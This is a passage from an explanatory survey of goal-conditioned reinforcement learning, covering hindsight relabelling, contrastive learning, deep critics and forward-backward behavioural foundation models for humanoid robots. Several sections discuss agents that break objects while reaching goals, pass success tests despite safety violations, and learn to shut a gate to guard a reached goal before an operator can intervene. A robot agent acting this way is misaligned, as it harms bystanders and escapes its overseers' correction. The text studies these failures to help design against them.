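Eight years later, *Act2Goal* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used relabelling to let a robot practise unfamiliar tasks. The robot's goal is a camera image of the finished scene. It first learns from human demonstrations. It then attempts the new task, relabels each short stretch of movement with the image its cameras recorded at the end of that stretch, and trains itself to reproduce the movements when given that image as the goal. In one test, a robot that had learned to insert a metal part into a hole had to put a drinks bottle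 into a cup holder. Its success rate rose from 30% to 90% within minutes of practice. In simulation, even training on failed attempts alone improved the results. A person still had to reset the scene when necessary.

Relabelling works less well when the agent rarely affects the thing that defines the goal. If the gripper never touches the box, the box ends where it started, so the relabelled goal is already met and every move earns the full reward. The single policies of 2017 overcame this problem. In *Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards with Hindsight Experience Replay*, Romio, da Silva and Melchiades (2026) trained a system that learns several sub-policies and a rule for choosing between them. With ordinary relabelling, it succeeded at moving objects less than 11% of the time. They added a second kind of relabelling, which treats a later position of the gripper as if the object had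 been there and rewards the arm for reaching it. Success rates then rose to as much as 90%.

### When a relabelled record is valid

A relabelled record is accurate only if the same moves would have had the same results under the new goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that this condition holds because the goal influences the agent's actions "but not the environment dynamics". For example, a box slides the same way whatever target the program has given the arm. The condition would fail if someone saw the target on a screen and cleared a path to it. The box's reaching the left side of the table would then depend on that person's help, which might not have come if the target had been elsewhere.

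Even when this condition holds, chance can make relabelling misleading. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, consider an environment with one extra action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. If there are 100 states, this jump reaches any particular goal one time in 100. But wherever the agent lands, relabelling with the final state records the jump as having reached its goal. The relabelled data therefore contains no failed jumps, so HER overestimates how often the jump succeeds and learns to choose it every time.

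*USHER* (2022) gives a more practical example, in which a robot can take a short route through a square that has a 75% chance of stopping it. HER overvalues this route because it underestimates the risk.

Kaelbling's all-goals updating avoids this bias because it also updates the values for goals that a move failed to reach. Blier and Ollivier also prove that HER is unbiased in deterministic environments where every goal is reachable from every starting state. They count many standard robotics tasks as deterministic, which helps explain why HER works well on them.

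### What the goal leaves free

The robot arm's goal is a yes-or-no test on one part of the state, the object's position. The arm's posture and the gripper's position can be anything. This makes the arm easier to use, because nobody has to specify where every joint should end up. It also makes relabelling simple, because the program only has to look up where the object went.

The reward also doesn't depend on what happens to anything else on the table. Suppose a glass of water stands between the box and the target. Pushing the box straight ahead takes 10 steps and knocks the glass to the floor, while going round it takes 14. Without discounting, the straight push earns a total of −9 and the detour −13, so training favours the straight push. The policy's inputs in the 2017 experiments described only the gripper, the object and the target, so they would not have included the glass, but adding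 its position would not change either total.

After relabelling, the reward still doesn't depend on side effects. If the arm breaks the glass and leaves the box 10 cm short of the target, the episode becomes a successful example of moving the box to where it stopped, and the broken glass doesn't change the recalculated reward.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes the same problem with a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but would then need one for every other object that might be in the way. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) compares this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI of specifying everything an action does not change.

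One argument is that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do other tasks later in the same place. Training in episodes hides this problem because the simulator resets the environment before the next task, whereas broken glass in a real kitchen would still be there for the next user.

Their proposed remedy adds a bonus for keeping other goals within reach. At the end of a task in state s, the bonus is

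β × average over goals i of E[ γ^Nᵢ(s) ]

where Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to reach goal i from s, and β sets the weight of the bonus. Breaking the glass makes every goal that involves an intact glass unreachable, so those goals add nothing to the average. The researchers estimated these values with a universal value function.

The bonus can also reward meddling. For example, the agent can keep more goals within reach by taking away food that a person is about to eat. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent's result with what would have happened by default, for instance if it had done nothing, and give no extra credit for preserving goals that would have become unreachable anyway. This comparison avoided both the side effects and the meddling in small grid worlds. The method needs a suitable default, which they assume the designer can provide.

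Some later methods assume that the untested part of the state doesn't matter. *GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends relabelling by assuming that an agent can get from any state that satisfies a goal to any other state that satisfies it. This is reasonable for an arm that can hold the same object in several postures, but false for the box and the glass, because no sequence of pushes restores a broken glass.

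Current robots can reach a goal without doing so safely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed simulated runs of robot policies that follow instructions in words, checking for excessive force, displaced objects and other hazards. In one example, the robot sweeps a salt shaker off the counter and still passes the success test. Fifteen policies had success rates above 90% on tabletop tasks, yet 18–28% of their runs violated at least one safety condition. In kitchen tasks, 38–56% of successful runs did so. Some of these violations are minor, since moving an object not involved in the task by more than 5 mm counts.

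Adding a general safety reminder to the prompt may not help much. In *SafeStage* (2026), another robot benchmark, about 70% of successful runs with such a reminder still violated a safety requirement.

A more detailed goal can rule out some of the damage. A goal image like those in *Act2Goal* could show the glass still standing next to the box. But it would specify only the part of the final scene that the cameras can see, and would not set all the limits on side effects that Drexler wants for a service.

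### A learning rule with no favourite goal

Relabelling comes closer to the idea of a service in how it treats different goals. It counts a failed attempt to move the box to the left as a successful attempt to move it wherever it went. As with Kaelbling's table, nothing in the learning rule makes one destination worth more than another.

The data can still be lopsided. If each move is stored once with the experimenter's goal and four times with replacement goals, four-fifths of the training examples have goals that came from the agent's own behaviour. An agent that often pushes boxes to the right therefore collects many successful examples of pushing right and few of pushing left.

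Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, tested how much this matters. They briefly trained a simulated agent to move right whatever its goal, then began the main training with goals spread evenly over the whole area. Q-learning with HER never overcame the initial bias, and another algorithm with HER recovered only partly, with large differences between runs. Most attempts ended on the right, and relabelling turned them into successes for goals on the right. The original goals stayed in the buffer, but nearly all the examples for them were failures.

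The researchers' own method uses each attempt twice, as a success at reaching the place where the agent ended up and as evidence about the goal it had been given. If the agent ended far from that goal, training lowers the estimated chance that its actions lead there. The agent trained this way recovered almost completely. The agents that did not recover had too little successful practice at going left. Their learning rule never assigned a higher value to the right-hand side, though a user might think they had a persistent goal there.

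## Learning to reach goals without a reward function

Hindsight relabelling still needs a reward function to score each action against the new goal, but contrastive reinforcement learning does not. It trains a network to recognise which states actually followed from an action, and uses the network's scores to choose actions. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposed the general method and showed that an earlier algorithm, C-learning, is a special case of it.

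### Telling real futures from random states

The method trains a critic and an actor together. The critic gives a score, f(s, a, g), to a combination of state, action and goal. The actor is the goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), which learns to pick actions that the critic scores highly.

To train the critic, the program takes a recorded move, action a in state s, and pairs it with two other states. One of them, g⁺, comes from later in the same recording. To choose it, the program steps forward from the move and stops at each step with probability 1 − γ, so it picks near futures more often than distant ones. The other state, g⁻, comes from a random point in the recordings. Training then raises the quantity

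log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻)))

The function σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1, which is the critic's estimate of the probability that the pairing is real. Neither term contains a reward. The term with g⁺ grows when the critic gives the real future a higher score, and the term with g⁻ grows when it gives the random state a lower one, which prevents the critic from scoring everything highly.

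The best possible critic has the score

f*(s, a, g) = log( p(g | s, a) / p(g) )

Here p(g | s, a) is the probability that a future state chosen in this way is g, and p(g) is the fraction of random states that are g. Suppose that in the five-cell corridor, cell 5 is the chosen future state 60% of the time after a step right from cell 3 and 20% after a step left. Suppose also that cell 5 makes up 40% of the random states. The step right then scores log 1.5, or 0.41, and the step left scores log 0.5, or −0.69, so an actor with cell 5 as its goal learns to step right. Dividing by p(g) does not affect the choice, because p(g) is the same for both actions.

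Like the universal value functions of Schaul and colleagues, the critic turns its inputs into two lists of numbers, φ(s, a) and ψ(g), and multiplies them to get the score. The actor trains on goals drawn at random from the recordings, then collects new experience, and the cycle repeats.

The random states also keep the critic from overvaluing lucky outcomes, whereas HER overvalues them in Blier and Ollivier's example of the random jump. A jump to one of 100 random states gives each state a p(g | s, a) of only about 1%, so the contrastive critic gives a higher score to an action that reliably leads towards the goal.

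The recordings come from attempts at many goals, so the critic learns what happened on average across those attempts, not what would happen if the agent kept pursuing g. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that each round of training still approximately improves the policy, provided the program discards recordings in which the agent would have acted very differently if its goal had been the state it reached. Discarding recordings can hurt performance, so they kept them all in their main experiments, which the guarantee therefore doesn't cover.

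In those experiments, contrastive learning was the only one of four methods to solve the hardest robot-arm task, picking up an object from one bin and placing it in another. When the researchers replaced exact positions with camera images, contrastive learning succeeded at that task less than half the time, but the methods they compared it with, including a version of HER, made no progress.

### Networks with up to 1,024 layers

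Reinforcement learning networks that take positions and velocities as input usually have two to five layers, far fewer than large language or image networks. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tried much deeper networks with contrastive learning. Their ten simulated tasks involved a robot arm that moves objects, a four-legged robot called the Ant, and a humanoid. The agents learned only from their own attempts, without demonstrations.

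In this version, the score is the negative of the distance between φ(s, a) and ψ(g), and the critic has to pick the real future out of a batch of 512 candidates. Training raises

log( exp f(s, a, g⁺) / Σⱼ exp f(s, a, gⱼ) )

The numerator increases with the score of the real future, and the denominator adds up the scores of all the candidates, so the critic does best when it scores the real future much higher than the rest. To keep deep networks trainable, the researchers used residual connections, which add the output of each block of layers to its input. They also rescaled the signals inside each block, and performance was much worse without this.

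Each test lasted 1,000 steps, and the researchers counted how many of them the agent spent near its goal.

| Task | Steps near goal, 4 layers | Steps near goal, 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid, no maze | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

Wang and colleagues summarise the gains as 2- to 50-fold. The largest multiples partly reflect very low starting points. In the humanoid's big maze, the gain was about a thousandfold, but the deeper agent spent only 6% of its time near the goal.

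Performance often jumped at a particular network depth instead of rising smoothly, and new behaviours appeared at these jumps. The humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the target with 4 layers, but walked there upright with 16. In the U-shaped maze, a 64-layer agent struggled at the wall and fell, while 256-layer agents vaulted over it or sat on top and wriggled across.

Performance in the U-shaped maze was still improving at 1,024 layers. Only the critic's two networks were that deep. The researchers kept the actor at 512 layers because its training became unstable. The run took 134 hours, compared with about 3 hours for a 4-layer agent.

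Deeper critics helped partly because they learned the shape of the maze. In one maze, the Ant had to move away from its goal at first. A 4-layer critic gave high scores to places that were close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between, while a 64-layer critic's scores followed the path around the wall.

Better exploration also mattered. The researchers had one network collect experience while a deep network and a shallow one both learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collecting network was deep, but both did poorly when it was shallow, because the experience it collected covered too little of the environment.

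Extra depth did not help HER or other methods that update each value from the estimated value of the next state. Depth may also not be the only way to get these gains. *ANCRe* (2026), which changes the connections between layers, reports that a 16-layer network can match or beat a network four times as deep in the same kind of test. In *Three Steps at a Time* (2026), the critic scores sequences of three actions instead of single actions, and a 2-layer network did about as well as an ordinary 16-layer one in the Ant's hardest maze.

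### Learning only from recordings

Adding layers helped much less when agents could not collect their own experience. Wang and colleagues also tested their networks on OGBench, a benchmark in which agents learn from fixed recordings. In two of three environments, performance fell sharply as the networks grew from 4 to 64 layers.

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) builds its benchmark from 85 sets of recordings, most of them of simulated robots in mazes or robot arms handling objects. After training, the agent has to reach five test goals in each task. When the recordings contained long trips through a large maze, the Ant trained with contrastive learning reached its goal 83% of the time. When they contained only short trips, which the agent had to join together, it succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 67% for a method that plans through intermediate goals. Contrastive learning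 does poorly on short trips because the critic's real futures always come from the same recording as the move, so its training includes no direct example of a route that starts in one recording and ends in another.

It also did poorly at arranging cubes, succeeding 19% of the time with one cube, 10% with two, 4% with three and never with four.

More recent methods do better on long tasks. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* reports that on five of OGBench's hardest tasks, contrastive learning averaged 17% success, the best earlier method 55%, and the paper's own method, DCRL, 64%. DCRL repeatedly cuts each recorded trip in half, learns the values of the shortest pieces first, and multiplies them to get the values of longer ones. A separate update combines routes from different recordings. When the researchers trained on long pieces before short ones, success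 in a giant humanoid maze fell from 93% to 18%.

Unlike contrastive learning, DCRL assumes that the same action always has the same result. Park and colleagues included mazes with teleporters that send the agent to one of three exits at random, one of them a dead end. When the Ant learned from long trips in such a maze, contrastive learning did best of six methods, at 53%. With a simple moving point instead of the Ant, it reached only 24%, against 45% for the best method. An algorithm that assumes predictable results reached 86% in an ordinary maze of the same size but only 4% in the maze with teleporters.

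#### How much the goal code matters

Contrastive learning produces a code for each goal, ψ(g), and many researchers have tried to design better codes. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested how much a perfect code would help. For several OGBench mazes, they calculated the exact shortest distances from a set of landmarks to each goal and gave the agent those distances as the goal's code.

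In the large Ant maze, an algorithm called GCIVL succeeded 30% of the time with the exact code and 32% with a learned one. It also reached 32% when the researchers gave each maze cell a code of random numbers, which contained no information about distance. Contrastive learning succeeded 81% of the time with the exact code and 82% with the learned one. The exact code had no consistent advantage, though there were exceptions, such as a gain of about 20 percentage points for contrastive learning in one simpler maze.

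GCIVL's success rate was about 40 points higher when the same random codes described the agent's own position than when they described the goal. A related encoding that needs only the agent's coordinates, not a map, raised success from 32% to 84%. Sakib and colleagues found no such benefit for robot arms, and they did not test agents that see only images.

So in these mazes, the goal's code served mainly as a label for the destination. Random labels would probably work less well for destinations outside the recordings, because similar places would not get similar labels.

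How an agent receives its goal can still matter elsewhere. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) replaced the goal's coordinates with its direction and distance from the current position, measured in the critic's learned space. On an easy pushing task, success rose from 4% to 74%. The new input also changes how the agent receives information about the current position, so this result does not contradict the maze results.

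### Reaching a goal and staying there

Eysenbach and colleagues describe the objective of contrastive learning as to "go to that goal and stay there". The second half comes from how the program picks real futures. If the agent reaches g and stays, many of the future states the program picks will be g. If the agent only passes through, few of them will be. The probability that the critic estimates is therefore the discounted share of time that the agent spends at the goal:

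p(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = g | s, a)

The factor 1 − γ gives an agent that is always at the goal a value of exactly 1.

Many other methods count only the agent's first arrival at the goal, so their value is E[γᵀ], where T is the number of steps until that arrival. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* uses this definition, and the pseudo-discount of Schaul and colleagues has the same effect.

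The two definitions can favour different behaviour. Suppose a robot has to reach a marked spot three steps away in a busy passage. Once there, it has a 0.1 probability at each step of being knocked off by passers-by, and it can never get back. On the way, it could take two extra steps to shut a gate that keeps everyone out. The discount factor is 0.9.

If the robot stops pursuing the goal once it arrives, the direct route has a value of 0.9³ = 0.729. Shutting the gate delays arrival to the fifth step and lowers the value to 0.9⁵ = 0.590, so the robot leaves the gate open.

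If time at the goal counts, the robot on the direct route is at the goal on step 3 with probability 1, on step 4 with probability 0.9, on step 5 with probability 0.81, and so on. Its value is

0.1 × (0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.9⁴ + 0.9² × 0.9⁵ + …) = 0.1 × 0.729 / (1 − 0.81) = 0.384

With the gate shut, the robot arrives on step 5 and stays for good, which gives

0.1 × (0.9⁵ + 0.9⁶ + 0.9⁷ + …) = 0.590

| What training counts | Gate left open | Gate shut | Better choice |
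|---|---|---|---|
| First arrival only | 0.729 | 0.590 | Leave it open |
| Time at the goal | 0.384 | 0.590 | Shut it |

The robot has the same goal in both rows, and both policies take that goal as an input in the same way. Only the termination condition in training differs, and this determines whether the robot guards its result.

*Learning Temporal Distances* (2024) includes results that relate time at a goal to the time of first arrival. For a policy that acts only on its current state and goal, the value of time at the goal equals E[γᵀ] multiplied by the value of starting at the goal. With the gate open, a robot that starts at the goal has a value of 0.526, so the value of time at the goal is 0.729 × 0.526 = 0.384. With the gate shut, the value of starting at the goal is 1. The two definitions therefore agree whenever nothing can remove the agent from its goal. Lei and colleagues make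 this assumption in their analysis of relabelling.

The discount factor, γ, determines how long a delay the robot would accept to shut the gate. At γ = 0.9, it would accept up to 6 steps. At γ = 0.99, the value Wang and colleagues used, it would accept up to 237. A designer who raises γ so that an agent can learn distant goals also makes the agent more willing to protect what it has achieved.

#### What agents learn in practice

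Park and colleagues define an objective that counts time at the goal, but their tests end as soon as the agent arrives, so it gets no credit for staying there or guarding the goal. Wang and colleagues run 1,000-step tests in which the agent does get credit for staying.

Swaminathan and colleagues measured how often an agent reached the goal and how many steps it spent there, and found that a method can do better on one measure and worse on the other. In the Ant's U-shaped maze, their main method reached the goal in 55% of episodes, against 41% for ordinary contrastive learning, but spent fewer steps there on average (238 against 261).

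An objective that counts time at the goal does not ensure that an agent becomes good at staying there, because staying also depends on how the agent practises. On a hard pushing task, one version of the method headed straight for the final goal during training. It reached the goal in 69% of test episodes but kept the object there for only 39% of the steps after first arrival. Another version practised with temporary goals that changed every 25 steps, which gave it many examples of reaching a place and remaining there. It reached the goal in only 48% of episodes but kept the object there for 66% of the remaining steps.

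*ChronoSRL* (2026) combines the two definitions. It trains one estimate of first arrival and another of time at the goal, and its policy maximises a weighted sum of the two.

When only arrivals count, an agent can reach its goal in a bad condition. Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026), in *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic*, discuss agents that learn to reach a distant goal through intermediate ones. If an intermediate goal specifies only a position, a hopping robot may reach it in a posture from which it cannot continue. Their method stops rewarding the agent for a goal once the agent reaches it, but the rewards for later goals still encourage the robot to arrive in a usable posture.

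#### Which objective suits a service

Some services, such as holding a door open, require the agent to stay at the goal. The first-arrival value fits better when the service ends on arrival, as when delivering a parcel. *SUN* (2026) proves that if an episode ends at the goal, the probability of arriving within n steps is at least V − γⁿ⁺¹, where V is the first-arrival value and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and V = 0.729, the agent has at least a 62% chance of arriving within 20 steps.

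A delivery robot that maximises the parcel's time at the goal has a reason to keep the parcel in place after the customer considers the job finished. It might shut a gate so that nobody can move the parcel. Shutting the gate is much narrower in scope than seeking power in general, but it could still inconvenience everyone who uses the passage.

Switching the robot off on arrival would not solve this problem, because in the example the robot shuts the gate on the way to the goal, before an operator has any reason to stop it. By then, the policy has already learned to value time at the goal. If a task ends on arrival, the designer has to make it end on arrival during training too.

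## Policies that take a whole reward function as input

A goal state describes only how a task should end, so it leaves out much of what people ask for. "Take the parcel to the gate, but keep off the grass" also concerns the route, and "Walk at two metres a second" has no end point. A reward function can express both requests, by subtracting points for each step on the grass or adding points for each step at the right speed. With several methods, a user can supply the reward function after training and get a policy for it without further training.

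### Successor features

Suppose a delivery robot can reach the gate in three steps, the first two on the lawn, or in five steps along a path. Its first step commits it to one route, and the episode ends at the gate. Two features describe each step. The first is 1 if the step reaches the gate and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the step lands on grass and 0 otherwise. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) writes the reward as a weighted sum of such features:

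r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

Here φ is the list of features and w is a list of weights, one per feature. Only the weights change from task to task.

The successor features of a policy, ψ, are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it follows that policy:

ψ(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

With γ = 0.9, the lawn route reaches the gate on the third step, for a total of 0.81, and touches grass on the first two steps, for a total of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The path reaches the gate on the fifth step, for a total of 0.656, and never touches grass. The value of a route is ψ · w.

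| Route | Gate total | Grass total | Value when grass costs nothing, w = (1, 0) | Value when each grass step costs 0.2, w = (1, −0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lawn | 0.81 | 1.9 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Along the path | 0.656 | 0 | 0.656 | 0.656 |

The robot should cross the lawn under the first reward and take the path under the second. Switching rewards takes two multiplications and an addition per route.

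This calculation compares policies the agent already has, but a new reward may require a policy that nobody has trained. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, therefore trained one network to estimate successor features for a whole family of policies. In the usual form, set out in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023), a list of numbers z selects the policy, which picks the action with the highest ψ(s, a, z) · z. For a reward with weights w, the user sets z = w. The result is a universal value function whose goal input is a set of weights.

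The weakness is that the designer has to choose the features before knowing the tasks. A robot whose features cover only the gate and the grass cannot represent a penalty for mud. *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) points out that the weighted sum is not restrictive in itself, because a designer could always add the desired reward as another feature. But covering every possible destination in advance would require one feature per state, and a robot with continuous movements has infinitely many states.

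### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, replaced the designer's features with learned ones. Their method starts from how often the agent will visit each state. In the form that later humanoid systems use, the discounted number of visits to s′, after action a in state s and then following policy π_z, is

M(s′ | s, a, z) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ₊₁ = s′ | s, a, π_z)

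These visits are enough to calculate the policy's value for any reward. Multiply the visits to each state by the reward there, and add up the results:

Q_r(s, a) = Σ_{s′} M(s′ | s, a, z) r(s′)

A full table of visits would be far too large, so two networks approximate it with short lists of numbers:

M(s′ | s, a, z) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′)

The forward list F summarises where the agent is heading, and the backward list B summarises how a state can be reached. The factor ρ(s′) is the fraction of stored training states that are s′. Putting this product into the formula for Q_r gives

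Q_r(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · z_r, where z_r = Σ_{s′} ρ(s′) r(s′) B(s′)

The task vector z_r is simply the average of r(s)B(s) over the stored states. To use the system, a program scores a sample of those states with the user's reward function, computes the average, and gives it to the policy

π_z(s) = the action a with the highest F(s, a, z) · z

When z = z_r, F · z is the policy's own value function for the reward r. The policy therefore takes the action with the highest value under that function in every state, which is the condition for optimality. Touati and Ollivier prove that if F and B are exact, the policy is optimal for every bounded reward function. If they are approximate, the possible loss grows in proportion to the error.

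Training needs no rewards. It relies on a consistency condition much like the one in Kaelbling's table of distances:

M(s′ | s, a, z) = P(s′ | s, a) + γ E[ M(s′ | s₁, π_z(s₁), z) ]

Here s₁ is the state that follows s. The program repeatedly draws a random z, some recorded moves and some unrelated states, and adjusts F and B to reduce the mismatch between the two sides. The policy changes too, because it depends on F.

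#### The lawn again

Suppose the robot's memory holds ten states: one at the gate, four on the grass and five on the path. Suppose also that training has produced lists of two numbers, with B(gate) = (10, 0), B(grass) = (0, 2.5) and B(path) = (0, 0). For a reward of 1 at the gate and −0.2 on the grass, the task vector is

z = [ 1 × (10, 0) + 4 × (−0.2) × (0, 2.5) + 5 × 0 × (0, 0) ] / 10 = (1, −0.2)

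If grass carries no penalty, the same average gives z = (1, 0). F is (0.81, 1.9) for a first step onto the lawn and (0.656, 0) for a first step onto the path. F · z therefore reproduces the values in the table.

Suppose the path is wet cement and the user adds a penalty of 1 for every step on it. Because B(path) is (0, 0), the penalty adds nothing to the average. The task vector is still (1, −0.2), so the robot walks through the cement. A third number in each list could represent the path and fix this.

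#### Requests that combine several states

For simple tasks, the user can set z directly without computing the average. To reach a state g, the user sets z = B(g). To reach g while avoiding a state h, the user sets z = B(g) − λB(h), where λ is the strength of the penalty for visiting h. To reach the nearer of two equally good targets, g₁ and g₂, the user sets z = B(g₁) + B(g₂). The optimal values for this last task differ from the sum of the optimal values for each target, but F can learn them because it takes z as an input.

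Touati and Ollivier tested the method in two mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in Ms Pacman. On ordinary goals, the version with the longest lists matched goal-conditioned Q-learning, and in Ms Pacman it learned faster than Q-learning with hindsight relabelling. In the examples they show, the method also handled tasks with forbidden areas or pairs of targets, which can't be given to an agent that was trained only to reach single states. They give no success rates for these tasks.

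Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) ran a broader set of tests in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* and found that forward-backward agents reached 85% of the performance of agents trained with the reward, provided the recorded data were good.

### Humanoids that accept rewards, poses and motions

Researchers call a policy of this kind, trained once and then prompted with many tasks, a behavioural foundation model. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) describes the first one for a humanoid body, Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated figure with 23 movable body parts.

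A humanoid that tries random movements mostly falls over, so training also uses 8,902 recordings of human movement, about 29 hours in total. The recordings show positions but not the muscle or motor commands behind them. A separate network learns to distinguish the policy's movements from the recorded ones, and the policy is rewarded for movements that resemble the recordings. The policy trains for 30 million steps, using task vectors that are derived from the recordings, derived from states it has reached, or chosen at random.

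The finished policy accepts three kinds of prompt, all converted to a task vector with B:

- For a reward function, z is the average of r(s)B(s) over stored states. Scoring the states and computing the average takes about ten seconds.
- For a pose, z is B of that pose.
- For a motion, z combines the B lists of the next few frames, and the program updates it as the motion proceeds.

Tirinzoni and colleagues compared the policy with agents that they trained separately for each reward, pose or motion.

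| Prompt | Measure | Base model | Largest model | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 reward functions | Average return | 152 | 180 | 250 |
| 50 poses | Success rate | 48% | 66% | 98% |
| 990 new motions | Success rate | 83% | 84% | 94% |

On rewards, the base model earned 61% as much as the separate agents, and the largest model earned 72% as much. The base model averaged 73.4% across all the measures. On poses, it did slightly better than a goal-conditioned policy trained with the same recordings, which succeeded 44% of the time.

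Returns may understate how useful Meta Motivo's behaviour was. Fifty people watched clips of it and the separate agents and judged that both carried out the reward tasks about equally often, but they found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and the separate agents in 4%. A reward for moving forward does not specify how to move, so an agent trained on that reward alone may move bizarrely. The recordings provide examples of how to move.

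#### From simulation to a physical robot

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the Unitree G1, a physical humanoid robot. They trained in simulation with 40 recorded motions, each several minutes long, and varied the robot's mass, friction and other properties so that the policy would cope with real conditions. They also penalized movements that could damage the robot, such as pushing a joint to its limit.

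The robot followed rewards for walking speed, wrist height and pelvis height. Adding a reward for walking backwards to one for raising its arms made the robot do both at once. When Li and colleagues computed the task vector for the same arm-raising reward from different samples of stored states, the robot raised its arms in different ways.

Sampling also made results for some rewards unreliable. In simulation, results for a slow walk were fairly consistent, but a few attempts at standing still went very badly. Overall, the deployable policy scored 26% lower on rewards, 11% lower on poses and 2% lower on motions than an idealised version with perfect information about its body and an unvarying simulator. Li and colleagues did not compare the deployable policy with agents trained separately for each task.

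#### Terrain and objects

BFM-Zero observes only the robot's own body. As *BeJEPA* (2026) notes, its learned goals leave out the robot's position and the direction it faces. A user can therefore specify a posture or a speed, but not a place in the room.

In *P-BFM* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues gave the policy a depth camera but kept terrain out of B. A reward for walking forward therefore produces the same task vector on any terrain, and the policy adjusts its steps to stairs, slopes or blocks. After a push, the robot resumed unfamiliar motions on varied terrain 61% of the time, compared with 17% for a forward-backward system without a camera. The task vector did not control direction and speed precisely enough, so the researchers added separate inputs for both. Without the speed input, the robot sometimes stepped in place in front of an obstacle. They give examples of reward prompts but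 no scores for them.

*I-BFM* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a box's position and the robot's contact with it to the states that B summarises. Rewards can then refer to the box, and one policy can carry, push or kick it. The robot succeeded in 94.3% of ordinary carrying tests and 89.3% of those in which it fell over. A system that plans its movements succeeded in 1.3% of the tests with falls.

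To make the system carry a box, the researchers still had to write separate reward functions for phases such as grasping, transporting, lowering and releasing. The system switches between the resulting task vectors according to distance, contact and progress.

### Rewards that the system cannot represent

The wet cement example is a small case of a general limit. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact forward-backward representation needs lists at least as long as the number of state-action pairs. With shorter lists, the errors in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. A robot with continuous movements would need infinitely long lists, while BFM-Zero uses lists of 256 numbers.

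The theorem does not show that the rewards people care about are among the bad ones. Touati and Ollivier expected short lists of numbers to preserve broad patterns and blur fine detail. In a maze, with lists of 25 numbers, the agent often stopped right next to its goal. Blurring would do less harm to a reward for approaching a doorway than to one for standing on a particular tile.

Zheng and colleagues also point out that F, B and the policy all change together during training and may never converge. Their simpler version learns F and B for one fixed policy, the one that collected the data, and improves on that policy once for each new reward. It performed 24% better on average than the original method.

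Longer lists do not always help. Computing z as an average is equivalent to a least-squares fit, which makes the represented reward as close as possible to the real one across all the stored states. If only a few of those states earn a high reward, the fit can get them wrong while matching the others well. In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), Tu, Chiang and colleagues used a related method to test lists of different lengths in an Ant maze. The success rate with the least-squares fit was 74% with 50 numbers but only 9% with 500.

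Tu and colleagues then adjusted z to widen the gap between states with high and low rewards, without changing the policy. Success stayed between 80% and 88% at every length. The same adjustment raised the scores of a Meta Motivo-type model on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks. On nine of OGBench's maze and object tasks, it raised average success from 31% to 39%, about the same as the 38% achieved by a goal-conditioned policy that used the same features. Part of the shortfall in earlier systems therefore came from how they translated the reward into z, rather than from the policies themselves.

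Even with better translation, a policy cannot produce behaviour it never learned. Meta Motivo performs poorly on ground movements, which are unlike most of its recordings, and Li and colleagues say that BFM-Zero's range also depends on its training motions. How an agent collects experience matters too. When Tirinzoni and colleagues trained a new agent only on Meta Motivo's 30 million recorded steps, without practice of its own, it did substantially worse than Meta Motivo.

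Searching for task vectors can somewhat extend what the policy can do. In *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026), Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues left BFM-Zero's network unchanged and searched in simulation for sequences of task vectors that had a desired effect on an object. They found sequences that made the humanoid climb over a hurdle, lift a shutter, and open a door while carrying a cube, although BFM-Zero's training had included no objects. The search takes many simulated trials for each task, so it is slower than prompting.

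### Writing the right reward

Even a perfectly represented reward may not describe what the user wants. In the lawn example, with a penalty of 0.05 per step on the grass, the lawn route still scores higher than the path, 0.715 against 0.656. The penalty has to exceed about 0.08 before the robot takes the path. A user who wants the robot to stay off the grass has no obvious way to know this threshold, because it depends on the discount factor and the lengths of the routes.

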